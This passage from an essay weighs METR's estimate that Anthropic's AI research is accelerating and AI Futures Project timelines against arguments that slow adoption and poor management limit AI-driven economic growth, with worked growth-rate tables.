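The best current evidence comes from Anthropic, where staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models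 About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate has wide error margins, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. Readers also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

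One of the main milestones used by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", is the "automated coder". This exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its forecasts slightly in August. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

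Bad management at hauliers, hospitals and law firms would have little direct effect on these claims, which concern what AI can do and how fast one company improves it, but it would have a large effect on any step from AI progress to economic growth. If AI is improving twice as fast as before and a firm still takes two years to install a system, AI will advance as much during the installation as it previously did in four years.

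METR's evidence is also weakest for the abilities that would most help badly managed firms. It comes largely from tasks with clear answers, unlike the task of fixing a company whose staff disagree about what is wrong. AI research could accelerate for some time before AI became good at removing friction in organisations.

Laboratories also have weak links. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined how other work limits the benefit of faster coding. If programmers spend half their time on other work they can't speed up, even instant coding can only double what they get done. Management matters here too, because someone has to notice when choosing experiments has become the slow step.

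Laboratories also depend on outside suppliers. Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, argues that the main constraints on AI are computing and electric power, not the ability of the models. An electricity company with a local monopoly can therefore delay even a well-run laboratory's data centre. One slow supplier like this could matter more to a capability takeoff than thousands of badly managed hauliers.

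Customers who adopt AI slowly could slow the laboratories, mainly by leaving them short of money. Citadel Securities put American investment in AI at about $650bn a year, or 2 per cent of GDP, in early 2026. If the equipment lasts five years, each year's investment has to earn $130bn a year after running costs to break even. Investors may wait several years for that, but probably not for decades. Davidson's model doesn't include this risk, because he estimated how fast spending would grow without modelling where the money comes from.

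### How much of the disagreement is about adoption

The forecasts differ in what they measure as well as in their results.

| Source | Growth |
|---|---|
| Flight, February 2026 | Long-term growth stays near 2% a year |
| Cowen, 2025 and 2026 | AI adds about 0.5 points a year |
| Syverson, August 2026, on earlier technologies | They added 1 to 1.5 points a year for a decade or two |
| Davidson, 2023, first step of his best guess | About 9% a year |
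| Davidson, 2023, second step | About 30% a year |

The last two rows follow from Davidson's best guess, in the longer report, that the time the world economy takes to double would shorten by a factor of three or four, a couple of times in succession. The table starts from a doubling time of 24 years and divides it by three each time, giving eight years and then 2.7. Davidson warns that his economic measures don't allow for various possible delays. His growth figures therefore leave out slow adoption, which Cowen's guess emphasises.

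The two sides also look at different histories. Cowen points out that growth in North America has seldom been far from 2 per cent a year, despite enormous changes in technology. Davidson considers the whole world over thousands of years. In his data, growth accelerated dramatically but over centuries, with the doubling time falling from 539 years around 1500 to 33 years around 1913.

Syverson notes in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group that nobody has observed an economy-wide rise in productivity growth of 5 to 10 percentage points a year. American output per hour has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 per cent in the 2010s. That increase is already larger than the one Cowen expects from AI, but it began when investment in AI was still small, so AI can't be the only cause. Slow measured growth wouldn't rule out gains from AI either, because, according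 to Syverson, the early part of a productivity J-curve can hide a technology's benefits for more than a decade.

A simple calculation separates the size of AI's eventual effect from the time it takes. Suppose AI raises output by a given total, and the gain arrives at a steady rate until it has reached most of the economy. The table shows how much growth AI adds in each year of that period.

| Total gain in output | Over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 25 years |
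|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 100% (output doubles) | 41% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| 900% (output rises tenfold) | 216% | 26% | 9.6% |

If AI eventually doubles output but takes ten years instead of two, the economy grows at a rate that several fast-developing countries have experienced, rather than explosively. If the doubling takes 25 years, it adds 2.8 percentage points to annual growth, about twice the effect of earlier technologies. Slow adoption can therefore prevent an economic takeoff even if AI's effect is still large.

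But slow adoption alone doesn't explain Cowen's figure. Half a point a year adds up to only 13 per cent over 25 years, and at that rate AI would take about 139 years to double output. Cowen must therefore also expect a smaller total gain over those decades, and the human bottlenecks he describes are a reason to expect one.

Cowen's forecast, taken as a 13 per cent gain in output over 25 years, differs in both speed and size from that of a hypothetical forecaster who expects AI to double output in two years. Spreading the doubling over 25 years cuts the annual growth rate from 41 to 2.8 per cent, a factor of about 15. Reducing the total gain from 100 to 13 per cent cuts the rate by a further factor of nearly six. On a logarithmic scale, speed accounts for about 60 per cent of the disagreement, or about half if the hypothetical forecaster expects a tenfold gain. These figures depend on the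 assumed periods, and no survey of the two groups has measured the split directly.

Management accounts for only part of the delay. Regulation, construction and electricity supply would slow adoption even if every firm were well run. If output took ten years to double because of these factors alone, it would grow by 7.2 per cent a year. If bad management added two years, roughly how far badly managed firms lag behind well-managed ones in using AI, annual growth would fall to 5.9 per cent. If it instead doubled the period to 20 years, growth would fall to 3.5 per cent.

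If the total gain from AI is very large, growth would be high even with a long delay. A tenfold rise in output spread over 13 years would add about 19 per cent a year, the rate in a slow economic takeoff. To prevent such a takeoff, bad management would have to delay most of the economy's output, not just most of its firms, for more than 13 years.
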